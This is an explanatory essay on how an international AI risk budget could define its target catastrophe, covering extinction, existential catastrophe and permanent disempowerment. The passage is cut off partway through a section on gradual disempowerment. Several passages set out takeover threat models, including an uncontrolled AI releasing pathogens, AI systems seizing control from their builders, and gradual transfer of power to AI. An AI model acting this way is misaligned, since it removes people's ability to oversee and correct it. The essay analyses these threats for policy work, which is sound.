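# Defining the catastrophe that an AI risk budget would limit

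## What does an AI risk budget limit?

An AI risk budget is a proposed limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe over a stated period. The parties agreeing to it might be states, companies or both. The idea draws on climate policy, where governments share one temperature goal, and on aviation and nuclear power, where regulators set numerical limits on how often serious accidents may happen. It is part of a wider debate about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

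A limit on the probability of a catastrophe is meaningless until the parties define the catastrophe. Possible definitions range from a terrorist attack with fifty victims to the death of everyone alive. Most people would consider a 1% chance per decade very safe for such an attack but reckless for the death of everyone.

### An event, a probability and a period

Written out, a budget has three parts: a target event E, a probability p and a period T. The rule is

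P(E within T) ≤ p

This is a small variation on a standard form. In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick split risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies their account to AI. A budget combines the scenario and its consequences into E and specifies the period separately.

Public estimates of AI risk often omit a deadline or a precise outcome. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI does catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, Elon Musk at 20% and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%, according to the press article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). None of these figures has a deadline, and "catastrophic harm" could mean many things. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford quotes a more complete estimate from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher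 at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

Some risk estimates depend on a condition that is easy to miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, assuming someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task. If there is a 50% chance that someone builds such AI within T, a conditional 10% risk uses up five percentage points of the budget.

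How strict a limit is depends heavily on the period it covers. If E has the same probability q every year and the years are independent, its probability over n years is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At 1% a year, the probability over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. By the same formula, a limit of 1% over a century allows only about 0.01% a year.

| Limit as written | Equivalent per year | Equivalent per century |
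|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1% | 63% |
| 1% a decade | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 1% a century | 0.01% | 1% |

The constant yearly risk is a simplifying assumption. AI systems change quickly, so the risk probably does too, and a cumulative budget allows it to be higher in some years than in others. For example, a limit of 1% for the century permits about 0.1% a year for ten years if the risk then falls to almost zero. People who expect the dangerous period to be short because defences will improve have reason to prefer a cumulative limit, while those who doubt that later governments will keep the risk near zero have reason to prefer an annual one.

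Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a value of p for extinction, and his reasoning shows how easy it is to lose track of the period a risk covers. In the press article on coexisting with superintelligent AI, he starts from a tolerable nuclear meltdown rate of one in ten million a year. He concludes that an acceptable chance of extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and that AI systems are therefore "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". That ratio corresponds to an actual risk of about one in a thousand. With the executives' 10 to 25%, the ratio would be at least ten million. The two risk figures could be compatible if one is a yearly rate and the other a running total, but the quotation doesn't make this clear.

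A budget is also shared, unlike most existing limits. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, US regulators require nuclear operators to keep the risk of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. A hundred reactors at that limit would together carry a risk of about 1% a year, and the limit for each reactor would stay the same if someone built a hundred more. If the total were capped instead, the parties would have to divide it among themselves. This is simple in a narrower use of the term "risk budget" by *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring a single organisation's AI system. It adds together allowances for datasets, hardware and models, and requires the system's total risk to stay within the sum. Rival companies and states would have to agree on their allowances and track the total together.

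### The comparison with a temperature target

The 1992 United Nations climate convention aimed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define "dangerous". No climate treaty included a temperature limit until the 2015 Paris Agreement, whose parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. This may give some encouragement to people who favour an AI risk budget, because countries agreed on a loosely worded aim two decades before they made it precise.

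But the climate negotiators were setting a limit on something that can be measured. Where danger begins was, and still is, a judgement, but separate research groups can calculate the global average temperature from thermometer readings, and anyone can see how close it is to the limit. An AI catastrophe is a category, so somebody has to define it before anyone can count anything. Even then, the probability can't be measured directly. An event has an observed frequency of zero until it first happens, so the estimate has to come from models and judgement.

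*Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), lists reaching consensus on what constitutes a "catastrophe" among the likely obstacles, along with judging how probable and how distant each catastrophe is.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as a more successful environmental precedent, and attributes its success to clear scientific consensus, available substitutes and economic help for developing countries. The protocol also had the advantage of restricting chemicals that officials can measure in tonnes, so the parties didn't have to agree on any probabilities.

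### Earlier proposals for a number

A 2023 proposal for AI took a similar approach, explicitly modeled on the 2°C target. It would limit growth in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) to less than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. That is about 58% a year, or a factor of 100 in a decade. The trend at the time was about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 100,000 in a decade. Starting from the proposal's baseline of 10^24 operations in 2022, a model that used as much training compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would not have been allowed until 2029.

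The compute cap is attractive because compute can be counted and people with quite different worries could agree to the same limit. But it limits an input, and it doesn't give a value of p for any event. Nobody knows how the chance of catastrophe varies with compute, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. (The proposal included a correction for better algorithms, but someone would have to measure each gain.) Compute still appeals to negotiators. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a band of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations as a workable international reference for deciding which systems need scrutiny. Systems would get more attention under that reference, but their growth wouldn't be capped.

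Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limits on harm rather than on inputs. They define a risk threshold for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, as a likelihood paired with a severity. In their template, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They argue that whoever sets the threshold must settle its scope before choosing X and Y: which scenarios count, over what time, in what territory, through what kind of causation, and whether the limit applies to total risk or to marginal risk, the part that AI adds to a baseline.

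These choices change how strict a given number is. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk hardly changed, although the number in the limit more than tripled. They also suggest that a twelve-month period would suit the business cycle, but note that a group building a biological weapon may need several years, so its attack would fall outside that period.

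They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds (levels of model ability that trigger extra safety measures), and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They see a benefit in setting the acceptable level of risk before estimating the risk, because a company that sees the estimate first has an incentive to call it acceptable. But once the level is set, the company has an incentive to produce a low estimate. An AI risk budget would have the same benefit and the same problem, and governments as well as companies would make the estimates.

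Others have called for numbers without proposing a complete budget. Russell, speaking to NDTV, asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which would mean several budgets. PC Gamer reported that the physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control over superintelligent AI, which would produce an estimate but no limit. The International Center for Future Generations recommended that states agree on standard international thresholds and acceptable risk levels.

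There is little sign that any state or international body has since adopted a probability target. On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state and government and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The signatories name dangerous misuse and loss of control (AI systems acting outside human direction, with people unable to readily stop them) and commit themselves to common evaluation methods and incident reporting. The declaration contains no probability and no numerical definition of harm, roughly like the climate convention in 1992. Some other official document may contain a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' own policies and found that no provider expresses its risk tolerance as severity combined with probability. OpenAI earned partial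 credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

### Four candidates for the target event

In the 2023 statement, the catastrophe is human extinction. In Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*, Russell describes one way this could happen: people stand in the way of an AI system's goals, nobody can control the system any longer, and it uses robots to synthesise and spread new pathogens. He adds that this concern is about future systems, and that he considers human misuse the greater risk over the next year or two.

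Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose the ability to decide their collective future and never regain it. In the slow version that Russell describes in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, an office worker teaches an AI system to do his job, and the same thing happens in companies, governments and universities. People do less of the thinking, lose the skill for it and depend more on the machines, until they can no longer take the work back. This can happen without any deaths, and there may be no specific date on which it happens.

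Mass-casualty misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to kill or injure many others. A terrorist group might modify an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change, to help make a chemical weapon. Stephen Casper, co-author of a study of such attacks, defines one in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) as a terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. He and his colleagues took these figures from thresholds in some AI laws. The damage threshold means that an attack that hurts nobody could still qualify.

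A global catastrophe is very severe harm on a world scale from which humanity could recover. An engineered pathogen with the toll of COVID would be a clear case. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports a conversation in which Russell put that toll at 20 million lives and $16 trillion, compared with about 4,000 lives and $1 trillion for the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Russell also described a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or financial system for weeks. That would be a disaster for one country, but whether it counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold the parties set. It also depends on whether they measure harm in deaths or money, since by Russell's figures COVID was 5,000 times worse than Chernobyl in deaths but only 16 times worse in money.

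These candidates overlap. Extinction and global catastrophe are defined by severity, misuse by who acted and with what intent, and disempowerment by who holds power afterwards. If terrorists used AI to make a pathogen that killed twenty million people, the attack would be both mass-casualty misuse and a global catastrophe. Adding separate budgets for the two would count it twice.

### Tests for a definition

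Whatever catastrophe the parties choose, they should be able to tell whether it has happened. In September 2026, an AI researcher used the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026) objected to it on this point in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asking which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad. Permanent disempowerment is an obvious answer, but then the definition should name it and say what counts as disempowerment. A death toll is much easier to apply, at least once people agree which deaths to attribute to AI.

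People also have to be able to estimate the probability, and many doubt that they can. Harford quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who calls a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible figure. According to the Gulf News report, Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". Koessler and colleagues explain that part of the problem is that incidents are few and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. For a biological attack, they suggest splitting the path into steps, from the idea through acquisition to release, and asking separate assessors about each. This seems workable for misuse but is much harder for extinction, because nobody has a reliable list of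 the steps.

The parties also need to observe progress before the period ends. Harford notes that the usual way of checking a forecast, setting a deadline and waiting, is no use when the forecast is that all humans will die. He describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The small losses can serve as proxy events, which people can count while the large ones remain hypothetical. Harford says only that they might well be informative about larger risks, and that seems about right. A run of fatal accidents could reveal weak safeguards, but a decade without them would be poor evidence about a system that nobody has built yet.

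A definition also has to capture what people want to prevent. The compute cap does this badly, since people don't object to large training runs in themselves. Counting deaths does better but misses disempowerment. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to begin with harms that are fairly easy to measure, such as fatalities, but warn them not to neglect harms that are harder to measure. The warning matters more for a shared budget, because a number that many parties have negotiated is hard to change.

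Finally, the parties have to accept the event as one worth limiting. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns the choice of risk tolerance, in principle, to regulators acting through democratically legitimate processes. In a survey that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites, between 51 and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Neither arrangement resolves disagreements between the parties about which dangers are real. Some critics consider talk of extinction a distraction from job losses and discrimination, and a government that shares their view has little reason to spend money on keeping the probability of extinction low. All eighteen signatories in Paris accepted wording on misuse and loss of control, but the United States and China did not sign.

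## What counts as extinction or existential catastrophe?

Human extinction looks like the easiest target event to define, because it depends only on whether anyone is still alive. But many researchers who study the worst outcomes want a broader category, existential catastrophe, that also covers outcomes such as a permanent global dictatorship. They define it in several conflicting ways. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys these definitions and tests each one against difficult cases. Treaty negotiators would face most of the same cases, although she isn't writing for them.

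### Extinction of what?

The simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, is too broad. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. Greaves therefore limits the definition to premature extinction. A risk budget does something similar by specifying a period. *Homo sapiens* could also go extinct without a disaster or any early deaths, if evolution or genetic enhancement changed people's descendants so much that biologists classed them as a new species.

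Greaves's improved definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. "Sentient" means able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. If Earth became uninhabitable, humans who had settled other planets would count as survivors. Unrelated aliens wouldn't count, because their existence wouldn't reduce the loss. More controversially, sentient AI systems would count. Greaves argues that replacement by another kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as the replacements have the intelligence and sentience that make humans special.

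That position may be reasonable in ethics, but it would be strange in a treaty. If sentient AI systems killed every human, the target event would not have happened, and few governments would sign a treaty with that definition. The probability would also be harder to estimate, because forecasters would have to judge whether the AI systems could feel anything, and there is no agreed test for that. Negotiators would probably do better to define the catastrophe as the death of all humans, or of so many that the species does not recover, and to exclude gradual or voluntary change into a new species. Someone would still have to decide how small and scattered a surviving population can be before it can no longer recover.

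Both versions leave out disasters that people survive, and Greaves lists three. A nuclear war or pandemic could leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support without hastening extinction.

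An extinction budget would not limit any of these. Its advantage is that "extinction" is a descriptive term, so people can tell whether it applies without first deciding how bad extinction would be. A government that worries about its citizens' grandchildren and one that believes it has a religious duty to preserve humanity can agree on what counts as extinction while disagreeing about why it matters.

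### Counting lost value

Greaves includes disasters that people survive by defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. One way to make this precise is to judge events by their actual results, so that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

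Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on its long-term results, which nobody knows at the time. Suppose a group uses AI to take over the world and its rule looks permanent. If the regime collapses after ten years and civilisation recovers, there was no existential catastrophe. People living under the regime therefore couldn't tell whether the event the treaty targets had happened.

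Some events that qualify also look harmless. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road. The small change in timing affects which people later come into existence, which leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. In hindsight, the definition counts helping the pedestrian as an existential catastrophe. Greaves doesn't think this is a fatal objection, since nobody could have predicted the outcome and so nobody had a reason to prevent it, but a monitoring body couldn't use such a definition.

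The alternative is to judge an event by what it does to the expected value of the future, which is the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In slightly simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))

Here EV is the expected value of the future before the event, EV(C) is its expected value given the event, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is the fraction that counts as "large". Greaves suggests 90% for α but says 50% would also be reasonable.

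Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on α. In a made-up example, extinction has a value of 0, the expected future 100 and a permanent dictatorship 5. If a takeover leaves a 1% chance of escaping dictatorship and returning to 100, the expected value falls to about 6, a loss of 94%. The takeover then counts whether α is 50% or 90%. If the chance of escape is 20%, the expected value falls to 24, a loss of 76%, which counts if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

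The same danger can use different amounts of the budget, depending on how the parties count it. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a takeover within the treaty period, and a 20% chance of escaping it if it happens. With α at 50%, this risk uses two percentage points of the budget. With α at 90%, it uses none. If the parties judge by actual results, it uses 1.6 points, because only takeovers that last will count.

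Greaves also has to specify what "given the event" means. In a case she calls *Secret lock-in*, dictators with powerful AI have made their rule permanent, but only their inner circle knows, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow them. If analysts simply update their probabilities when the truth comes out, the expected value of the future falls sharply, and the discovery itself qualifies as an existential catastrophe. This seems wrong, because the damage happened at the takeover.

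She solves this by judging an event by what it would cause rather than what it would reveal, a method called counterfactual imaging. The discovery doesn't make the regime any more permanent, so it no longer counts. A treaty would need the same rule, because otherwise a laboratory might bring about the target event just by publishing strong evidence that AI was much more dangerous than anyone had thought.

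The definition must also specify which probabilities to use. Greaves prefers those that the evaluator's evidence supports. She also considers objective chances of the kind found in ordinary descriptions of the world, as when John F. Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The choice matters for a treaty because rival states hold different evidence, some of it secret. If each state relied on its own evidence, the same event could count as an existential catastrophe under one state's assessment but not under another's.

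### Losing potential

The best-known definitions refer to potential instead of expected value. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't mention extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" to mean roughly what Bostrom means by intelligent life that originated on Earth.

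"Potential" could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this definition with a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. Because the best future is still possible, humanity's potential is intact and the dictatorship doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, which is surely wrong. If we take the definition literally, even extinction might not count, because a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom.

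"Potential" could also mean how well things would go if humanity made the best possible choices from now on. This reading also leaves out dictatorships, which are disasters largely because nobody expects humanity to make the best choices under them. Greaves concludes that the only satisfactory reading of "potential" is expected value, and she would rather use that term directly. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value.

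Bostrom says more than Ord about which futures are desirable. He sorts existential risks by whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, and whether it then uses it well. Getting stuck below that level is one way to fail. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that on this definition, if humanity lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction through nuclear war in the near term.

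This would cause immediate trouble in an AI treaty, because a permanent ban on advanced AI could produce such a plateau. A government that wanted the ban and one that wanted to build the technology could each cite the same text to accuse the other of risking an existential catastrophe.

An expected-value definition has a milder form of the problem. Greaves shows that if some very good development is neither almost certain nor almost impossible, losing it may lower expected value enough to count as an existential catastrophe. She suggests using "event" only for things that happen, which would exclude never settling space, for example. But a ban would still be an event, and she accepts that an event could qualify if it made a very good development much less likely.

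### Whose values?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object more generally to definitions that refer to value or potential, which they argue come from a "Techno-Utopian Approach" with three parts: total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever maximises total wellbeing; transhumanism, the view that there is value in moving beyond the present human form; and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should sometimes determine what people do now.

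Few people accept the whole combination of views. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be correct, but they object to a small group deciding for everyone else which risks are worth taking.

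The complaint has some basis in the field's history. Beard and Torres write in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that research on existential risk has gone through three waves, and that the first had an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. The complaint therefore applies most clearly to the early definitions. Ord's later definition tries to stay neutral. He treats humanity's potential as the full set of possible futures, and proposes that people make the world safe before holding a "Long Reflection" on which future to choose.

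Cremer and Kemp don't think this works, because people have to do some of the reflection first to know which futures to protect the world from. The protective measures also involve choices about values. Bostrom has argued that preventing some technological disasters may require extreme surveillance and policing, which some people would find reassuring and others appalling. Cremer and Kemp see an advantage in Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition, because readers can see the values in it and reject them. They also complain that the standard definitions give no threshold for the severity of a loss or the probability that it is permanent.

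They propose studying the likelihood of extinction and global catastrophes separately from the ethics of how bad these events would be. They expect most people to agree that extinction should be avoided but to disagree much more about everything else. As a first step beyond extinction, they suggest describing dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

Greaves isn't responding to them, but some of her arguments work as replies. She argues that we discuss existential catastrophes precisely because they would be so bad, and she doubts that a definition without evaluative words would make disagreements easier to handle. People with different values might then disagree about how bad the qualifying events are instead of about which events qualify, and she sees no clear advantage in either. She also notes that apart from extinction, nobody has produced a purely descriptive definition.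 She considers it desirable to leave α vague because the concept itself is vague.

These replies seem adequate for a discussion between philosophers, but a treaty is different. The parties to a budget have to agree on which events qualify, but not on exactly how bad those events are, so a descriptive definition is clearly better for them. The takeover example shows that they also can't leave α vague.

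Greaves describes a method that negotiators could use. They can start from an evaluative definition and then replace the evaluative words with a description of the cases that matter most in practice. A treaty might simply list extinction, permanent world dictatorship and a collapse of civilisation without recovery. Each party could accept the list for its own reasons. The list would miss any disaster that nobody had thought of, and its items would need definitions of their own. (Deciding when people have permanently lost control of their future is especially hard.)

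In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues adapt a scheme of Bostrom's to rate events on three scales: the proportion of humanity affected, the level of harm to those people, and the time it takes to return to normal. An existential risk is at the maximum on all three. This definition doesn't refer to humanity's potential. Negotiators could put numbers on at least the first and third scales, but they would still have to agree on what "normal" is.

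Any definition that requires harm to all of humanity excludes some of the worst things people have done. *Endgame Philosophy* makes this criticism of Bostrom's 2002 definition, under which genocide is not an existential risk because it happens to one group. A people that has suffered genocide might reasonably refuse to treat it as a lesser matter and ask for a second budget with a lower threshold of harm.

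### How much worse is extinction than almost everyone dying?

If a budget covers only extinction, a war that kills 99% of people does not count towards it. Whether this makes sense depends on how much worse it is to lose everyone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first and second outcomes, but he thought the difference between the second and third was greater.

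With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 80 million. If only the number of deaths matters, extinction is about 1% worse than that war.

Totalists, who judge an outcome by the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, get a very different answer because they also count the people who would have lived later. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10^16 lives, over a million times the present population. If those lives would be good and the survivors of the war are sure to recover, extinction is, on this view, more than a million times worse than the war.

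The qualification about recovery matters because if the survivors have only a 90% chance of recovering, the war also destroys a tenth of the future in expectation, and extinction is only about ten times worse than the war. Other estimates of the number of future lives are far higher. Cremer and Kemp report one of 10^58, which assumes that humanity's descendants spread through space and run simulated minds. Totalists who agree completely on ethics could therefore still give extinction very different weights.

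Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On such a view, people who never exist lose nothing, so the main difference between Parfit's two wars would be the last 80 million deaths. Greaves says only that the implications of these views for extinction are less clear. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose work Cremer and Kemp discuss, argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it prevents billions of births.

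But someone can reject totalism and still think extinction much worse than the deaths alone. Some philosophers hold that humanity has value in itself, which is a reason to want it to survive but not a reason to want as many future people as possible.

Others think preventing suffering is much more important than creating happiness. They may not regard extinction as especially bad, particularly if it is painless and the future would have contained a lot of suffering. Some argue that early extinction would be good on balance because of the harm humans do to other animals. Greaves notes that even those who don't find extinction terrible would probably want to prevent some other outcomes on her list, such as a totalitarian takeover.

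Some people might object to Greaves's requirement that the loss be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates more people this century than the total number expected to live after 2200, all of whom live in torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and the world goes back to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, but her definition excludes it because it isn't permanent. Greaves accepts this because the case is unrealistic. Somebody whose first priority is to prevent suffering may prefer a separate category for such events, like the suffering catastrophes in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*.

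In a negotiation, these differences would affect how strict the limit on extinction risk should be more than whether to have one. A totalist would want a vastly stricter limit on extinction than on a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, while someone who counts only deaths would see little reason to set different limits.

### How lay people judge Parfit's comparison

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", didn't specify the kind of catastrophe, and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

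In the largest experiment, researchers randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. In the control group, 213 of 257 people ranked the outcomes as expected. Only 50 of those 213, or 23%, thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

The other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but would have no future after losing everyone. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They ran only the control and good-future versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

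| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages cover only people who ranked the outcomes as expected, and show how many of them found the difference between 80% and 100% greater. The increase over the control was statistically significant for every altered version except sterilisation in the American sample and the very good future in the existential risk group. In the existential risk group, only 28 people answered the comparison in the control version and 37 in the other.

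The control results limit how bad most participants could consider extinction. Someone who thinks the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead is greater than the step from 80% dead to extinction must think extinction is less than twice as bad as the catastrophe that kills 80%. If only deaths mattered, it would be 1.25 times as bad. The minority's answer sets no such upper limit. They could think extinction is three times as bad or a million times as bad, and their answer to the question would be the same.

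With Parfit's original figure of 99%, the minority would probably be even smaller. The first step would then include almost all of the deaths. It would also include more of the damage to the long-term future, because recovery is less certain after 99% of people die.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long-term consequences. They suggest that more careful thought might lead people to agree with Parfit, and they found that participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with him. This may be right, but reminding participants of the long-term consequences also gives them an argument for one side, and a similar reminder about the victims might have moved their answers the other way.

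Answers about the very good future show what people think if they accept an extremely optimistic assumption. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers, the average participant expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. So the control answers may be fairly close to what people would say under their own assumptions, at least their assumptions about the quality of the future.

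More recent surveys show broad agreement that extinction would be bad, but fewer people give it top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66–70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within about a century would be bad, while 7–9% thought it would be good.

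When 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet Americans in the 2019 survey had tended to say that reducing the risk of extinction deserved funding more than other areas of government did. The surveys worded the question differently, and people's answers seem to depend a lot on whether they have to compare extinction with specific alternatives.

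Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. These answers don't show how much risk the public would accept, because people can want a government to keep the risk of extinction below 1% without wanting preventing it to take priority over hospitals.

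But the answers suggest that the public might resist a budget that required large sacrifices elsewhere, and explaining the reasoning may not help much. In one experiment, Americans took a 10-to-15-minute course on expected value, including the idea that an unlikely disaster can deserve priority if enough is at stake. They gave extinction no higher priority afterwards than people who hadn't taken the course.

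## When has humanity been permanently disempowered?

A budget that covers only extinction leaves out futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Negotiators could add permanent disempowerment as a second target event, but people use the phrase for several different outcomes, some of which don't happen at a particular moment.

### Four outcomes with one name

In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize control against the wishes of the people who built them. Leonard Dung argues in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because competition will lead somebody to build systems capable of doing so once they can be built. He counts extinction as disempowerment. Under that definition, a treaty that already limits extinction would count it twice, so it makes more sense to use the word only for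 outcomes that people survive.

In a gradual transfer, people and institutions hand decisions to AI systems bit by bit because the systems decide more cheaply or better, and no one seizes control.

A small group can also use AI to take power. A general with autonomous weapons doesn't need soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Business owners and officials could reach a similar position slowly and legally if everyone else's work stopped being worth paying for.

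In the mildest case, people lose control but later regain it. For example, engineers might need weeks to remove an AI system from a hospital network, but afterwards they control the network again.

| Outcome | Does it have a date? | Who has lost power? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by AI systems | Yes, though people may only learn it later | Everyone | Probably not |
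| Gradual transfer to AI systems | No | Most people, and perhaps everyone in the end | Easily at first, then with growing difficulty |
| Permanent rule by a few people using AI | Yes for a coup, no for a slow concentration of power | Everyone except the rulers | Not if it is truly permanent, but nobody can know that at the time |
| Loss of control that people later reverse | Usually | The system's operators and those who depend on it | Yes |

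Whether the risk budget should cover rule by a few people depends on who has to lose power. If disempowerment means that every human has lost power, a world ruled by a single human dictator would not count. If it means only that most people have little say, critics could argue that it happened long ago. A treaty would probably have to refer to most people losing influence they have now. Some governments may resist that wording because they could be among the few who end up in charge.

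*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists extreme concentrations of power among the dangers humanity "can probably survive", and treats AI systems able to disempower humanity as a "greater and more irreversible" risk. But people can survive under a dictatorship that never ends, so survival is the wrong test for permanent disempowerment.

### How people could lose influence gradually

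*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them just by being useful, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has relied on human work. If AI does the useful work, both kinds of influence weaken.

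American workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Because workers spend what they earn, companies make what workers want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, there may be few tasks left for people to move to. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions would be slower than competitors that don't. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, which would speed up the change.

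Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute economic disempowerment. In the relative case, people might live well on dividends or state payments, and growth figures would look excellent, while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In the absolute case, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

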